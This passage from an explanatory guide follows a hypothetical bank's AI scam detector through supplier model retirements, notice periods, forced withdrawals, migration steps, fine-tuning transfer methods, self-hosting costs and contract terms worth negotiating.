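The retraining schedule in the earlier examples works only if the base model stays available. If the bank rents the model, the supplier decides when to retire it, even if a different interval would better suit the bank's costs. Retirement also forces a larger change than a routine retrain, because an adapter works only with the base model it was trained on.

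### The end of fine-tuning at OpenAI

Suppose the bank built its scam detector by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on OpenAI's platform. In May 2026 the company told customers it was "winding down the fine-tuning API and platform", as one of them reported in *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability*. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model lost access on 7 May, and those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days lost it on 2 July. Remaining customers can start training jobs until 6 January 2027. Fine-tuned models will keep working until OpenAI retires their base models.

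For most of them that will be soon, because OpenAI gave notice on 14 October that it would shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, along with every model fine-tuned from them, on 14 January 2027. The bank will therefore be unable to retrain the detector from 6 January and will lose it on 14 January. OpenAI recommends GPT-6 Luna as the replacement, but by then customers will have no self-serve way to fine-tune it.

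The notice period was also shorter than the bank might have expected. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, unless safety or compliance requires a faster timeline, and three months for specialised variants. It gave three months for GPT-4.1 and stated no reason in its notice.

OpenAI scheduled its Evals platform, where customers stored and ran tests, to close on 30 November 2026, with existing tests becoming read-only a month earlier. Its store of reusable prompts was due to close the same day. A bank that kept its tests and prompts only there would lose them six weeks before GPT-4.1 shuts down, when it would need them to compare GPT-4.1 with a replacement.

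Microsoft offers the same models as OpenAI but retires them on a different schedule, ending training before it ends use. Its June 2026 schedule let existing customers fine-tune GPT-4.1 until at least 14 April 2027 and use the results until 14 October 2027, nine months after OpenAI's shutdown. The bank could have trained again on Microsoft's service with the same examples. But new customers could start fine-tuning GPT-4.1 only until Microsoft retired the base model on 14 October 2026, the day OpenAI gave its notice, so a bank new to the service would have been too late if it had waited for that notice.

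Other suppliers still offer fine-tuning. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* record that it became generally available for three Gemini 3 models on 19 October 2026 and for Gemini 3.8 Flash on 20 November.

### Terms at the other suppliers

When Microsoft launches a model, it sets a retirement date, usually 18 months later, and it sends a reminder at least 60 days before that date. It doesn't extend these dates, and it can retire a model sooner over a security or compliance problem. The bank knows early when it must move, but Microsoft names the official replacement only 90 to 120 days before retirement. The company reasons that an earlier choice might be out of date by the time customers needed it.

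Customers can set a standard deployment to upgrade when Microsoft sets a new default version, to upgrade only when the current version retires, or never to upgrade, in which case it stops working at retirement. When Microsoft retired two versions of GPT-4o in March 2026, it upgraded standard deployments to GPT-5.1, which it had not previously offered as a standard deployment. A bank that used standard deployments to keep its data in one region could not have tested the new model in that region beforehand.

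Model lifetimes also seem to be getting shorter. Microsoft's June schedule gave GPT-5.1 18 months but GPT-5.2 only 12, so the newer model was due to retire on 12 December 2026, five months before the older one.

In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before retiring a model, and it rarely gives much more. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 61 days and Claude Opus 4.5 has exactly 60, ending on 22 January 2027. However, Anthropic also publishes the earliest possible retirement date for each model, normally about a year after release, which the bank can use for planning.

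Amazon, which rents out many companies' models, often keeps them available longer than those companies do. Anthropic stopped serving Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November 2026, but AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* gives 8 April 2027 as the last day on Amazon's Bedrock service. The model's provider may raise the price for the last three months. In an earlier case, Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost $6 per million input tokens (words or word fragments) and $30 per million output tokens, according to Barking Iguana's *Exam Room · Advanced Generative AI Developer*. At those prices, the bank would pay only $210 a month if each of its 10,000 monthly messages used 2,000 input and 300 output tokens.

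For models launched since 7 September 2026, AWS's *Model lifecycle* sets a notice period of either six months or 45 days, so the bank should check which applies before it builds on a model. Once notice begins, customers can't start new fine-tuning jobs, and they may lose access if they don't use the model for 15 days. The bank could lose access to a standby version this way, but the dated questions it sends to its standby every morning would also keep that access open.

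Google's service for developers gives the least warning. Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August 2026. According to its change log, it deprecated the model on 8 October and began sending requests for it to Gemini 3.8 Flash the same day. The search study described earlier found some negative flips between these two models, so rerouting could make the bank's system worse at particular cases without causing an error message. Google announced on 18 September that its Gemini 2.5 models were not deprecated, but it deprecated two of them on 2 November and began rerouting their requests on 1 December, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*.

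Google's cloud platform is steadier. Google Cloud's *Answer generation model versions and lifecycle for the Answer API (Legacy)* cites a policy that keeps a base model available for six months after the next version's release. In mid-November the platform still offered Gemini 3.7 Flash for some types of request. The two services' shutdown information can be hard to reconcile, though. *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite retirement date*, a customer's post, reports finding no shutdown date for that model on one service and a date of 20 October 2026 on the other.

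Preview models, which suppliers release for early testing, are unsuitable for regulated work. Google gave 18 days' notice before shutting down a preview of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on its developer service in May 2026. One firm was using the same preview on Google's cloud platform as a "strict decision-making criterion" and considered even minor changes in output a serious risk, according to its post *Regarding the deprecation schedule for gemini-3.1-flash-lite-preview on the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*.

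### Notice periods and validation times

The bank's change table lists a new base model as a material change. The bank might need two weeks to choose a replacement, four to rewrite prompts and train an adapter, two for regression tests, six for validation and committee approval, and three for parallel running and a limited release. That makes 17 weeks, or 119 days.

| Supplier and model | Time available | Compared with 119 days |
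|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 182 days | 63 to spare |
| OpenAI, GPT-4.1 | 92 days | 27 short |
| Microsoft, from when customers can test the replacement | About 90 days | 29 short |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.5 | 60 days | 59 short |
| Amazon, newer models with the shorter notice | 45 days | 74 short |
| Google's developer service, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29 days | 90 short |

A bank that waits for the supplier's retirement email will usually run out of time to replace the model. It should start work on the replacement 17 weeks before the earliest possible retirement date. Anthropic promised to keep Claude Haiku 4.5 until at least 15 October 2026, so a bank using it should have started in mid-June. The model was still active in early December, but Anthropic could now give 60 days' notice at any time.

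If a model lasts 52 weeks and the bank starts work on release day, the model goes live in week 17 and is in use for 35 weeks. The bank spends 17 of those weeks preparing the next model. If the model lasted 18 months, the bank could use it for 61 weeks. The bank should therefore treat expected lifetime as a main criterion when it chooses a model, alongside accuracy and price.

### A withdrawal without notice

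A notice period does not protect the bank if a government forces the supplier to withdraw a model. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and customers who relied on them went without them for 19 days, until 1 July (Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, 2026).

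The hypothetical bank could cope with such a gap by having fraud staff read every message. It would receive about 6,300 messages in 19 days, and reading them would take 420 hours and cost about $25,000. A bank with a hundred times as many messages could not do this, and would need a second model that it had already tested and validated.

The second model should come from a different supplier. Renting the withdrawn model through another cloud company would probably not have helped, because the order applied to the model itself. The bank could also reduce its exposure by using the most advanced models only where it needs them. A scam detector built on one of Anthropic's smaller models would presumably have kept running.

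Each time fraud staff add a scam description to the main model's prompt, they should also add it to the backup's prompt and rerun the tests on both models. Otherwise, the backup will apply an outdated policy when the bank switches to it.

### Moving to a replacement

1. **Find every use of the old model.** Anthropic lets customers export their usage by model and access key, and OpenAI and Microsoft publish retirement dates in a form that software can check daily. The search should include the grader and the backup, since suppliers retire those as well.
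2. **Choose a model that will last.** Microsoft's June schedule recommended replacing GPT-4o mini, due to retire on 1 October, with GPT-4.1 mini, which was due to retire on 14 October. AWS (2026) offers a migration tool that excludes models within 90 days of retirement, but the bank takes 119 days to move, so its own minimum should be at least a year.
3. **Save the old model's answers.** Once the supplier shuts the model down, nobody at the bank can run it again. The bank should put the whole release set through it several times and store the replies, along with the records it needs for complaints. Anthropic preserves the weights of its retired models and hopes to reopen access some day, but a complaint can't wait for that.
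4. **Retest with nothing else changed.** Running the new model with the old prompt shows which failures come from the model alone.
5. **Rewrite the prompt and settings.** Retell AI, which sells voice agents, moved its customers from Gemini 2.5 Flash to a newer model on 2 May 2026, ahead of a shutdown that Google had planned for June. One customer's agent stopped working properly because its prompts suited the old model, as aamran, in *Why gemini 2.5 flash is removed?*, complained. Google went on serving the old model to developers until December. Settings can disappear too. Anthropic's newest interface rejects any request that sets the temperature, so a bank that relied on a temperature of zero for consistency has to measure the variation again.
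6. **Retrain the adapter or drop it.** Engineers should train the new model on the existing examples and compare it with the same model using only a written policy. If the version without an adapter passes every layer of the release set, the bank can drop the adapter and avoid depending on a fine-tuning service.
7. **Run both models in parallel, then release the new one in stages.** *Gemini migration guide* also recommends a load test, because a model that answers well may still be too slow at busy times.

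If the bank has to switch models before finishing this work, it should use its rehearsed fallback instead of letting the supplier choose an untested replacement.

### Carrying a fine-tune over to a new base model

Could the bank keep what it taught the old model instead of training again? Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, tested a simple method on models with downloadable weights. They subtracted the old base model's weights from those of its fine-tuned version, then added the difference to the new base model:

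new fine-tuned weights = new base + (old fine-tuned − old base)

When the weight changes from fine-tuning Llama 3.0 were added to the base version of Llama 3.1, its score on GPQA rose by 10.7 points without further training, passing the score of Meta's own fine-tuned Llama 3.1. Both models have 8 billion weights. In a second experiment, transferring fine-tuning for particular languages produced scores on a general-knowledge test that were 15.5 points higher in Turkish and 4.7 points higher in Malagasy than those of Meta's fine-tuned Llama 3.1.

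The method worked best when the two base models were close enough that models made by averaging their weights also performed well. It can't work between models whose weights are arranged differently. *Trans-LoRA* (Wang and colleagues, 2024) avoids this limit by using a language model to write synthetic examples of the task, which engineers then use to train an adapter for the new model. The new adapters mostly matched or beat the old ones, even when the new model came from a different family.

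Neither method would save the hypothetical bank much, because it still has its training examples and compute is only a small part of its $100,000 release cost. A transferred adapter needs the same tests as a retrained one, and it keeps anything the old adapter learned from a withdrawn policy. Transfer is more useful when a firm has had to delete its examples for privacy reasons or wants a starting point for further training. Adding the difference directly requires the weights of both models, which suppliers such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't release for their main models.

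### Running a model on the bank's own machines

A bank that downloads a model's weights can keep them for as long as it likes. No supplier can reroute the bank's requests, and engineers can reload a five-year-old version to investigate a complaint.

A bank that rents the same model from a hosting company doesn't get this stability. Amazon plans to stop hosting more than twenty models with downloadable weights on 30 March 2027, including Llama 3.3 and several from Mistral. Hosting companies may also change such models without notice, as monitoring by Chauvin and colleagues suggested. But the bank can still move the same weights and its adapter to another host.

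Self-hosting would cost the bank about $131,000 a year. Two processors at $3 an hour, one of them on standby, would cost about $53,000, and an engineer spending ten hours a week on security patches, serving software and faults would add $78,000. The total is close to the cost of forced migrations, which at $100,000 each would come to $149,000 a year if the bank had to move every 35 weeks, or $85,000 if it had to move every 61. Avoiding those migrations would save less than this, since some would replace retrains that the bank had planned anyway. On these figures, control is a better reason to self-host than cost.

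The model also becomes outdated. Its developer may stop fixing faults, and newer models will handle slang, languages and long conversations better. The bank can keep retraining the adapter and choose when to change the base model, but it will eventually have to change it to keep up.

Politics can also affect downloaded models, because many of the best are Chinese. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees published a report that called American companies' growing use of Chinese models a security risk. It recommends barring these models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and warns that removing them later would take years, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). The recommendations are not law and would not bind a British bank at home. But a bank that builds on Qwen and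 has American operations should test an alternative now, while it has time to choose.

### Terms to ask for in a contract

Standard terms leave most of the risk with the customer, and a small bank may have little power to change them. A larger one can use its supervisors' interest in third-party models as an argument for better terms, such as:

- **Notice that matches the bank's own migration time**, here at least 17 weeks, with exceptions only where the law requires a faster withdrawal.
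- **No automatic replacement.** Requests to a retired model should fail, so that the bank's fallback starts. An untested model that answers in its place is harder to notice.
- **Access to the replacement in the same region and type of deployment** for the whole notice period.
- **Continued access after shutdown.** OpenAI sometimes sells dedicated capacity for this, and Amazon allows private arrangements between a customer and a model's developer.
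- **Separate dates for the end of training and the end of use**, as Microsoft sets, with the right to export all training examples, prompts and test results.
- **Notice of changes to serving software, hidden prompts and filters**, as well as to the model itself.
- **Direct notice to a named team.** Anthropic emails customers who use its own service, but tells those who rent its models through a cloud platform to check the dates themselves.
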